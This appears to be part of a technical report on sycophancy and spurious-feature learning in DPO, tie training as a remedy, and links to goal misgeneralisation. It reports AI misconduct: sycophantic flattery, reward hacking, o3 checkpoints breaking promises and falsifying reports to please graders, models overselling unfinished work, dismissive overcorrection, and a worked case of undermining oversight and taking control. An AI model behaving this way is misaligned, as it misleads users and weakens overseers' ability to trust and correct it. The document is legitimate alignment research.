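Other training methods that contrast good and bad responses had a similar effect. KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO gave rates between 32.4 and 44.5 per cent. Some of these figures are less reliable, since nearly half of the second answers from one APO model were unreadable. Supervised fine-tuning on only the winners gave 21.3 per cent, so imitation without contrast can produce nearly half of the increase.

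In Blank and colleagues' results, Tulu 3's official DPO stage reduced the sycophancy rate from 11.4 to 7.0 per cent. This counts against their claim that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself. When they replaced the responses in the preference pairs with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO instead raised the rate to 27.0 per cent, so the choice of teacher models seems to matter more than the method. All the student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only test was to challenge their answers to factual multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for larger models or other forms of sycophancy.

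### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system followed an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the case did not involve DPO. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

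OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. The company's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

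If rewards combine as a weighted sum, a modest change in the mixture can turn a penalty for agreeing with users into a reward. Suppose the primary signal gives agreement a weight of −0.1 and users' ratings give it 0.3. The combined reward favours agreement once ratings make up more than a quarter of the mixture. Mixing preference pairs from two sources can affect DPO in much the same way.

The episode is therefore evidence that user approval can reward sycophancy, but it provides little evidence about the DPO loss. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates the ratings from the other changes. The account is more informative about testing. Most evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. User preference tests have the same weakness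 as the ratings, because they can also reward sycophancy.

### Sycophancy in more recent models

Sycophancy still varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. The models' rates of sycophancy ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

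Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Each model's weights stayed the same, so information about the user can affect a chatbot's sycophancy independently of training.

The newest figures from developers are less specific. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give excessively discouraging or dismissive responses. That would be consistent with a correction that sometimes goes too far, much as a strong length penalty can make answers too short.

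Factual tests also miss some of the sycophancy users experience. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* in which 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. A single sycophantic exchange made participants less willing to apologise after a conflict. They still preferred the sycophantic models, so training on preference labels from such users would directly reward sycophancy.

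### Sycophancy before preference training

Models may instead acquire sycophancy from pretraining or instruction tuning, and preference training may only amplify it. Pretraining text includes many polite exchanges, and the example answers used in instruction tuning are usually cooperative. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Some forms increased during reinforcement learning, but using the same preference model to choose among responses reduced others.

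The Olmo 3 results support part of this explanation. When a challenge named a specific wrong answer, the model switched to a wrong answer 97.5 per cent of the time before DPO and 96.7 per cent afterwards, so DPO could hardly have caused this behaviour. DPO did increase the model's tendency to give in when the user offered no alternative.

Preference training can also reverse the behaviour, so "amplification" is too weak a word for that increase. The same starting model ended at 38.1 or 0.6 per cent depending only on which response in each pair was labelled the winner. But the student trained on swapped labels still gave in 81.7 per cent of the time when the user named a wrong answer. Neither study tested its model before instruction tuning, so the evidence cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of pretraining.

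## Adding equally good pairs to the training data

A penalty on length or agreement works only if someone has identified the feature and can measure it, and Blank and colleagues could not identify the features that made their models sycophantic. Moya and colleagues propose a remedy, tie training, that in principle does not require identifying or measuring the feature. It adds pairs of equally good responses, called ties, to ordinary DPO data. For example, two replies to the baker might contain the same correct advice, one in 40 words and the other in 120. Tie training either picks the winner at random or includes the pair twice, once with each reply as the winner.

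Tie training also tests why a model fails when a spurious correlation is reversed. If the model fails because it puts weight on spurious features, ties that differ only in those features should restore its accuracy. Ties should help little if the model never learned to recognise quality, because they contain no information about which responses are better.

### Why random labels still teach

The DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$ is $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose a model prefers the longer of two equally good replies by a margin of 2. Its loss is 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when the label disagrees, an average of 1.13. A model with no preference has a loss of 0.69 either way. The loss is convex, so a confident error always costs more than a confident success gains:

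$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(m) + \ell(-m)\big] \;\ge\; \log 2, \qquad \text{with equality only at } m = 0$$

The gradient has the same asymmetry. At a margin of 2, a label that contradicts the model's preference scales the gradient by 0.88, and a label that agrees scales it by 0.12, so over many ties the margin shrinks towards zero. Changing the model's weight on accuracy does not shrink the margin, because the two replies are equally accurate, so training has to reduce the weight on length.

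*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* explains this geometrically. An ordinary pair only requires the winner to score higher, which leaves half of all possible weights, while a tie requires the two scores to be equal, which removes one dimension from the space of weights.

The labels on tied pairs need to be balanced. If the longer reply always lost, the weight on length would fall below zero and bias the model against long replies. Random labels balance only on average, so in a small set of ties they can favour longer or shorter replies by chance. Including each tie twice, once with each reply labelled as preferred, avoids this.

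### The equilibrium with ties

Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the data and $1-\alpha$ the share of ties. The winner of a tie leads by zero on every causal feature, and its average lead on the spurious features is also zero because the labels are random. Ties therefore contribute nothing to $\mu$. They add only to the spurious block of the second-moment matrix, through $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$, the average product of spurious leads among ties:

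$$\tilde\theta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\Sigma_{\text{mix}}^{-1}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\end{bmatrix}$$

The effect resembles a ridge penalty on the spurious weights alone, except that the data determine which weights to penalise.

Suppose the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other and each has a second moment of $\lambda_0$ in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in ties. Moya and colleagues then derive a bound on how much of the spurious weight remains:

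$$\frac{\|\tilde\theta_{s,\text{mix}}\|}{\|\tilde\theta_s\|} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

When 30 per cent of the pairs are ties and $\sigma^2 = 5\lambda_0$, at most 32 per cent of it remains. In simulations with five causal and five spurious features, the learned weights shrank as this formula predicts.

The proof relies on a stability assumption. In the paper's formula for the spurious weights, the bracket that combines mean bias and leakage must not grow when ties are added. This isn't obvious, because ties change both terms. But eliminating the causal weights first gives a simpler expression for the same weights:

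$$\tilde\theta_{s,\text{mix}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\Big(S + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\Big)^{-1}\big(\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c\big)$$

Adding ties doesn't change the last bracket, the winners' surplus of the spurious feature. It only enlarges the matrix that divides it. With one spurious feature, the assumption therefore always holds, and the fraction of the weight that remains is exactly $\alpha S/(\alpha S + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2)$.

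With several spurious features, the assumption can fail, and even when it holds, an individual weight can grow in size. Suppose that in every tie the longer reply is also more agreeable by the same amount. These ties constrain only the sum of the two weights. If the two features are otherwise independent and equally variable, training on many such ties would move a model's weights from 0.22 on length and 0 on agreement to about 0.11 and −0.11. The model would then score both replies in each tie equally but have a new bias against agreement. The spurious features therefore need to vary separately across ties.

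### Ties in the accuracy-and-length example

Take the earlier dataset with a correlation of 0.8, in which winners lead by 0.2 on both accuracy and length and DPO learns weights of $(0.22, 0.22)$. If 30 per cent of the data are ties whose length differences have a second moment of 5, then

$$\Sigma_{\text{mix}} = \begin{bmatrix}0.70 & 0.56\\ 0.56 & 2.20\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tilde\theta_{\text{mix}} = (0.37,\ 0.03)$$

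The weight on length falls by 86 per cent, more than the general bound guarantees. The weight on accuracy rises most of the way to 0.40, the value it would have if the model had no access to length. When the correlation reverses, the expected margin is 0.068 instead of zero, and the model ranks 57.9 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 50. While the correlation lasts, the model ranks slightly fewer pairs correctly, 58.2 per cent instead of 58.5.

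Ties also correct a bias in the other direction. In the dataset where winners were the same length as losers or shorter, DPO learned weights of $(1.11, -0.89)$. Adding the same ties changed them to $(0.50, -0.13)$. A length penalty would have made this bias worse.

In the sourdough pairs, accuracy, length and agreement always coincide, so moving weight from length and agreement to accuracy does not worsen the fit to those pairs. Adding any share of ties that vary length and agreement separately, however small, therefore moves all the weight to accuracy at the population optimum. With few ties, though, training would take a long time to reach that optimum.

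Tied responses are seldom exactly equal in quality. If their accuracy also differs, with a second moment of 0.1, the weights become $(0.36, 0.04)$, almost as good as with exact ties. If that second moment is 1, as large as in ordinary pairs, the weights become $(0.24, 0.07)$, because training on random labels then reduces the model's reliance on accuracy as well as length. Moya and colleagues simulated only the milder case, with values of 0.1 for causal features and 5 for spurious ones. In that simulation, near-ties reduced the spurious weights about as much as the theory predicts.

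### Results in a neural network and a language model

With ordinary data alone, the neural network ranked only 25 per cent of reversed pairs correctly, however large the training set. When ties made up a quarter of the data, it ranked about 70 per cent correctly. The improvement appeared only in larger training sets and reached its full size at about 32,000 pairs. The network continued to rely on the spurious features, but less heavily. Its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher on pairs where those features agreed with quality than on pairs where they opposed it, compared with a gap of about 70 points without ties.

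For the hotel benchmark, the researchers added about 2,140 ties to 5,000 ordinary pairs, so that ties made up 30 per cent of the data. The two hotels in a tie had nearly the same true value. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In "uninformative" ties, the irrelevant details followed the hotels' true values, as in ordinary pairs, so the details hardly differed between the two hotels. The researchers also tried mixtures of both kinds of tie.

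| Ties added | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| All uninformative | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 10% informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| 25% informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| All informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy under reversal by more than 22 points without lowering accuracy on familiar pairs. Llama must therefore have learned enough about price, distance and stars to choose well, and its reliance on the irrelevant details must have hidden this.

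The model with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. This could be because it mostly uses the causal features but keeps a little weight on the non-causal ones. Reversed details reduce every margin in proportion to the hotels' difference in value, which rarely changes the choice, whereas unrelated details add random noise that can decide a close comparison.

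The models with ties also trained on more pairs, which could explain some of the improvement. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* notes that uninformative ties add just as much data but helped less. This is good reason to think that extra data doesn't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie under reversal. But uninformative ties account for more than half of the total gain, and with the correlation removed they did about as well as informative ones. Moya and colleagues suggest that random labels on near-ties act as a weak regulariser. Longer training could also explain the gain from uninformative ties, and a run with 2,140 extra ordinary pairs would help separate the two explanations.

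A small share of ties gives much of the benefit. When the share of ties was varied, with five runs at each setting, average accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1 per cent without ties to 86.4 per cent when half the data were ties. The first 10 per cent, about 560 ties, produced 11.4 points of that 22.3-point gain. The standard deviation between runs also fell, from 2.9 to 0.9 points. The theory predicts such diminishing returns. With $\sigma^2 = 5\lambda_0$, the bound falls from 100 to 64 per cent of the original spurious weight with the first 10 per cent of ties, but only from 32 to 17 per cent as ties go from 30 to 50 per cent of the data.

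### Choosing the most useful ties

Some ties are more useful for training than others, and checking that two responses are equally good takes work. *Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, describes how to choose a small set of ties from a larger pool. Moya and colleagues build the pool by taking the winning response from an ordinary pair and changing only its spurious features. In the hotel task, they replace the winner's seven irrelevant details with those of another hotel.

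They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone, then calculate how much adding each tie would reduce its spurious reliance $E$ (the average squared spurious part of the margin, before multiplying by $\beta$). For tie $j$, the predicted reduction is

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j\big\rangle$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $m_j$ is the model's margin on the tie, and $d_j$ is the difference in spurious features between the two responses. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the spurious weights once the causal weights have adjusted.

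The $\tanh$ factor is the strength of the tie's push, and it is zero when the model already treats the two responses as equal. The factor in angle brackets depends on the direction of the push. It can be negative when the features interact, so some ties increase reliance. As long as the selected ties have little total weight, their effects add up, and the best $k$ ties are those with the highest $A_j$.

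This calculation needs gradients, an estimate of the loss's curvature and a way to measure spurious reliance. A rule that takes less computation ranks ties by the size of the margin alone, which requires only running the trained model and the reference policy on each response. Any preference between equally good responses is a mistake, so this rule selects the ties on which the model is most wrong. The paper proves that, in expectation, this is the best rule based only on margins if the spurious differences among ties follow a normal distribution of the same shape as in ordinary pairs. Under that assumption, the expected value of $A_j$ is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$, which grows with the size of the margin, whether positive or negative.

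In log-linear models, which the researchers could retrain with one tie at a time, $A_j$ correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower reliance in 99.8 per cent of cases. Selecting 100 ties by margin worked as well as selecting about 300 at random. The language-model experiments used the second hotel task and the emoji task, with a pool of 2,000 ties. The table gives accuracy with the correlation reversed. The Llama figures are averages over three seeds, and the Qwen figures come from one.

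| Ties added | Hotels, Llama 1B | Emojis, Llama 1B | Hotels, Qwen3 4B | Emojis, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 59.3% | 27.2% | 63.4% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% | 62.6% | 71.1% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% | about 82% | about 80% |

Without ties, Llama scored 30.5 per cent on the reversed hotels and Qwen scored 12.7 per cent. For Llama, the rule that needs less computation did about as well as the full calculation on hotels and better on emojis.

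Results on the direct tests of reliance also improved. Swapping a hotel's irrelevant details typically changed Llama's implicit reward by 5.2 before tie training, by 1.2 after training with the 500 selected ties and by 0.7 after training with all the ties in the pool. With all the ties, Llama's accuracy was between 95 and 98 per cent on all three hotel tests, so it had almost stopped using the irrelevant details.

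Tie training was less effective with the emojis. With all 2,000 ties, Llama scored 92.6 per cent when safe responses usually had more diamonds, 84.0 per cent when the response with more diamonds was chosen at random, and 75.5 per cent when safe responses usually had fewer. A model that ignored the diamonds would do equally well on all three tests. Without ties, Llama had scored 96.1 per cent on the first test, which matched the training pattern, so tie training also lowers the score while the correlation lasts.

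These results come from retraining the model from the beginning on the ordinary pairs and the ties together. Adding ties to a model that DPO had already biased worked better than retraining with 100 ties but worse with the full pool, where accuracy on reversed hotels reached only 80.2 per cent. After this further training on the full pool, swapping the irrelevant details changed the implicit reward slightly more than it had before, so the higher accuracy probably came from stronger causal weights rather than weaker spurious ones. A developer who finds a bias after training may therefore need to retrain the model from the beginning.

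Selecting ties saves less computation than you might expect from the number of ties, because scoring the ties requires a model already trained on the ordinary pairs. Selection is most useful when that model already exists or when people have to check every tie by hand.

### Objections and alternatives

Tie training removes a spurious correlation by adding data in which the correlation is absent. This can look like cheating, but ties are easier to add than most data because nobody has to find cases in which the better response is shorter, or even know which of two tied responses has more of the spurious feature. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* argues that a varied collection of ties would also reduce the weight on spurious features that nobody has identified. The theory supports this, but the experiments do not test it, because the researchers always varied features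 they already knew were spurious.

A harder problem is that someone has to judge when two responses are equally good. Judges who like long answers will call two responses equal when the longer one is slightly worse. In the accuracy-and-length example, suppose the judges value length a quarter as much as accuracy. Adding their ties changes the learned weights on accuracy and length from $(0.22, 0.22)$ to $(0.33, 0.10)$, which is close to the judges' own ratio of four to one. More ties from the same judges could not remove the remaining bias.

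Ties can still help if their judges are more careful than those who labelled the ordinary pairs. Suppose the ordinary labels depend only on how good an answer looks at a glance, which has a correlation of 0.8 with its actual quality. DPO then learns a weight of 0.40 on appearance and none on quality. If 30 per cent of the data are true ties in quality, with appearance varying as much as length did before, the weights become 0.06 on appearance and 0.27 on quality. Careful judgement of a minority of pairs can correct some of the errors in the majority, but the model will still be misled by appearance if the careful judges are.

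Judges who can recognise near-equal responses could instead pick the slightly better one, and the model could be trained on that preference. According to the post, this takes more work, and length or flattery is most likely to sway a judge when the difference in quality is small. The post's argument depends on how judges make close calls. A Bradley–Terry judge who cares only about quality chooses between equal responses at random, which produces the same labels as tie training. If a judge breaks ties in favour of the longer response, the choices add length bias to the data, and replacing them with coin tosses prevents this.

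Aimed preferences, in which the better response has less of the spurious feature, are a stronger alternative when such pairs are available. The post says that they reduce spurious weight more per example, but that ties nearly match them when the spurious weight is large. That is true only if a tie with both labels counts as one example. At a margin of 2, an opposing label has a weight of 0.88, while a tie's two labels have a net weight of 0.76, or 0.38 each. The better argument for ties is that they stop having an effect when the spurious weight reaches zero, whereas aimed preferences can overcorrect.

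*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) combines the two ideas. It uses pairs with the same facts in different styles, but always labels the style that tends to win in ordinary data as the loser. It then weights these pairs so that, over the whole dataset, winners have no more of that style on average than losers. This removes the mean bias that DPO would learn in its first step, but it can overcorrect if style is correlated with accuracy. In the accuracy-and-length example, this method gives length a weight of −0.13, compared with 0.03 for the same number of randomly labelled ties. *Style-Debiased DPO* does not report a comparison with random labels, so it is unknown which works better in practice.

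### Ties in real preference data

Many developers already have suitable pairs but discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar quality before DPO. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* suggests letting annotators declare ties and keeping those pairs. It also suggests asking a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or models check the result. This check matters because a longer version can easily gain content or jargon, as the rewrites in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study show.

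Tied pairs can also be made with the method in Liu and colleagues' RRM, which treats two responses written for other prompts as tied for the current one. These pairs are easy to make and require no knowledge of the spurious feature. But the two responses usually differ in substance as well as style, so the theory of tie training does not cover these pairs, and Moya and colleagues have not tested them.

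Some evidence suggests that keeping natural ties can do harm. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse and kept models closer to the reference policy. Tie training relies on this same pull towards the reference policy, but is meant to apply it only to spurious features. If two translations of similar overall quality differ in fluency and faithfulness, random labels weaken what the model learns about both.

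Nobody has yet shown that tie training reduces length bias or sycophancy learned from natural preference data. The largest model in the experiments has 4 billion parameters. The language-model tests measure how models choose between given responses or hotels, so they do not show whether a model trained with ties would write shorter or less flattering answers. Olmo 3's pairs from two fixed teacher models would be a demanding test, since nobody knows which features of those pairs cause sycophancy.

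## From spurious features to misgeneralised goals

Padding and flattery usually do limited damage, but Moya and colleagues connect them to goal misgeneralisation, which they warn could be severe in future systems. The comparison holds only if a learned preference for some feature can steer a capable model in situations unlike its training.

### An agent that ran past the coin

The idea of misgeneralised goals comes from reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

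An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the altered levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. But Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly increased how often the agent got it.

The reward was correctly specified, since only coins earned it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a correct specification does not guarantee that a system learns the intended goal, because other goals can fit the same training experience. They define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, without requiring any inner desire. A system misgeneralises its goal if, in a new setting, it fails at the intended task and behaves as though it were pursuing something else, but could do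 the intended task with at most a little tuning.

The Qwen model trained on invented hotels comes close to this definition. When the correlation was reversed, it mostly followed the irrelevant details, even though its results after tie training showed that it could have chosen far better. Length bias fits the definition less well because, although DPO often makes answers longer, a model that pursued length above all else would almost never stop writing.

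### Looking successful and being good

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, who helped develop tie training, describe the longer-term worry in their post on the method. In training, the best action is usually also the one that looks most successful, so a model learns to put weight both on being good and on looking successful. Later, it has the capability and freedom to do things that were impossible in training, such as undermining human oversight. These actions can look very successful while being very bad, and a model that puts enough weight on looking successful would choose them.

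Equal weights on being good and looking successful can be enough to make an AI undermine oversight. Suppose both weights are 0.22, as in the accuracy-and-length example, with $\beta = 1$. Suppose also that undermining oversight loses 3 units of goodness and gains 6 units of apparent success compared with acting honestly. Undermining oversight then scores $0.22 \times (6-3) = 0.66$ higher. In the post's simple model, an AI always takes the action with the highest score, so it would undermine oversight every time.

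A DPO-trained model instead samples its actions, and training multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{0.66}$, or about 1.9. If the reference policy would undermine oversight once in a million attempts, the trained model would do so about twice. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are ten times larger and the model would do so more than 700 times in a million. The danger therefore depends on how strongly training optimises the policy and how likely the action was beforehand, as well as on the weights.

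Apparent success may also have a ceiling, because a faked success can hardly look better than a real one. Faking would then offer an advantage mainly when real success is unachievable. If faking a result lowers goodness by one unit and raises apparent success by one unit compared with admitting failure, it scores higher only when apparent success has a larger weight than goodness. The population theorem doesn't establish that it does, because it gives neither the size nor the sign of the weight on apparent success.

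The argument is stronger if the two goals never conflict in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies in every training environment but conflict elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. The proof does not show how likely this is. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies when these are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback. Attempts to predict which goal an agent will learn, such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), are still limited to toy environments.

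### Language models trained to answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the closest language-model version of the coin experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The correct answer was always option A, so every reward was accurate, but a model could get the same reward by always choosing A as by solving the problem.

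The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in a random position. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and its share of A answers rose from 26 to 94 per cent. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though the shortcut of choosing A had worked perfectly in training.

Some models could still do the maths. According to a language-model judge, Qwen2.5 3B's reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose the wrong option on 66 per cent of all test problems. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19 per cent.

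The habit also spread to other questions. On one prompt that offered a harmful option and honest work, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was labelled A and never when it was labelled B. The model's preference for a position led to harmful choices even though it had learned no preference for harm. Further training with shuffled answers restored some models, but two runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84 per cent of 50 general-knowledge questions.

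The first stage of training may have made the shortcut easier to learn, because models gave only a letter, without any reasoning. This made the problems harder to solve but didn't make it harder to choose A.

### When a preference becomes a goal

A model that always answers A is acting on a fixed reflex. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes such reflexes from flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex continues even when the model has evidence that it no longer works, whereas a model pursuing a goal changes its behaviour to keep getting the same result.

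The difference between a reflex and a goal matters more as models improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system plans towards the wrong goal, getting better at predicting the consequences of its actions can make the problem worse. Better prediction does not make a reflex more dangerous in this way.

In the log-linear picture, a weight can produce either kind of behaviour, depending on the feature. Length is the same property in every conversation, so a weight on length produces padding everywhere. But a model has to infer what each judge will approve of, so a fixed weight on approval can produce very different actions for different judges. A more capable model can represent more features that depend on this kind of inference.

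In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models track what a grader rewards. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

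Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though breaking the promise would let it finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Similarly, in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not explain this.

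The results warrant some caution because they come from a single training run, the documents described situations similar to the promise task, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. In a validation test, the researchers trained one model to please users, but the method measured a slight preference for the grader on three of four evaluations, which they attribute to weak training of that model. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim.

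The same test could show whether a sycophantic model agrees out of habit or works out what each user wants to hear. In an online discussion of the work, *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers calls sycophancy a possible application but says the team has not explored such uses much.

### Reweighted features, changed beliefs or different personas

Moya and colleagues' theorem assumes that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features. The post defends this assumption as a rough approximation for post-training that uses relatively little computation. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in their internal activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Changing the weight on an existing concept is plausibly easier than building a new way of making decisions.

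Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels fits this account, since the two students' sycophancy moved in opposite directions. The o3 results fit it less well. If the synthetic documents worked as intended, they changed the model's beliefs about the grader but not its preferences. In the log-linear model, this would mean that the features $\phi$ changed and the weights $\theta$ did not, yet the late checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking differed by 78 percentage points.

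Training could also change which character a model plays. Under Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users meet. A change of character could explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment alongside goal misgeneralisation as a form of unintended generalisation. However, a larger weight on one feature that many situations share could also cause this broad misbehaviour.

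In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show how reinforcement learning could make a model generalise badly by selecting one of the characters it already plays. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to play two characters equally often. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but fell from 40 per cent to zero when the same questions were labelled B, because the model now always played Alice.

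They also analyse an idealised model that plays character $i$ with probability $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. If that character earns an average reward of $r_i$ in training, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

A character gains influence if it gets more reward than average in training, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. If two characters tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead. So if an honest character and one that only wants approval behave identically in training, which one ends up with more influence depends on which was more common after pretraining.

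Barzdukas and colleagues planted the characters and call their construction deliberately simple, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary models contain an Alice and a Bob. The success of tie training also doesn't show which account is right, because ties could work by reducing the weight on irrelevant features or by favouring characters that don't care about them.

### From small margins to long training

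The theorem also assumes small margins, but its conclusion can hold without them. In the sourdough pairs, accuracy, length and agreement never vary separately, so their weights stay equal however long training lasts and however large the margins become.

The DPO result is harder to extend to long reinforcement learning. The theorem takes the preference pairs as given, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts. If it finds a way to look successful without succeeding, more of its later attempts will use that trick. The grader may then detect the trick and penalise it, or miss it and reward it. Thornley and his co-authors leave reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards to future work.

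Højmark and colleagues provide some direct evidence on long training. They compared four checkpoints of the o3 run on 14 coding evaluations. The model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders on matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Its choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little. The trend varied between evaluations, but it suggests that long reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to graders.

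More varied training may not reverse this trend, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in every graded situation, so training would not penalise it. Tie training has a related limit. If a coin toss decides the label, a model whose only goal is to produce what the grader will reward would not favour either response, so there is no margin for training to shrink.

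### Whether sycophancy is misgeneralisation

A model can also go wrong because its training rewarded the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and notes that it can occur together with misgeneralisation. For DPO, the difference between the two depends on whether the labels identify the better response in the training pairs.

Sycophancy can come from a misspecified training signal or from misgeneralisation. Chatbot Arena's votes, and perhaps the user ratings in the GPT-4o update, directly rewarded some sycophancy, so they were misspecified. Olmo 3's preference labels usually penalised it, yet DPO still made the model more sycophantic, which looks more like misgeneralisation. Better labels would address misspecification, but fixing misgeneralisation requires training examples that separate response quality from the features that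 tend to accompany it.

The same question arises for apparent success. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work on difficult tasks and claimed to have finished when they had not. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, the models typically admitted that they had not. The post attributes this mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. If graders rewarded polished reports of unfinished work, the models learned what was rewarded, and misgeneralisation is not needed to explain the result.

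### Behaviour outside graded tasks

Redwood Research also describes how such behaviour could become catastrophic. Companies may train models on long tasks in real use, where success depends partly on whether anyone ever discovers the cheating. A model could then learn to pursue apparent success more broadly and over a longer term, and a sufficiently capable one might find that taking control is the most reliable way to secure it. Redwood attributes current models' behaviour to a mixture of drives and habits that worked in training, rather than to coherent goals of this kind.

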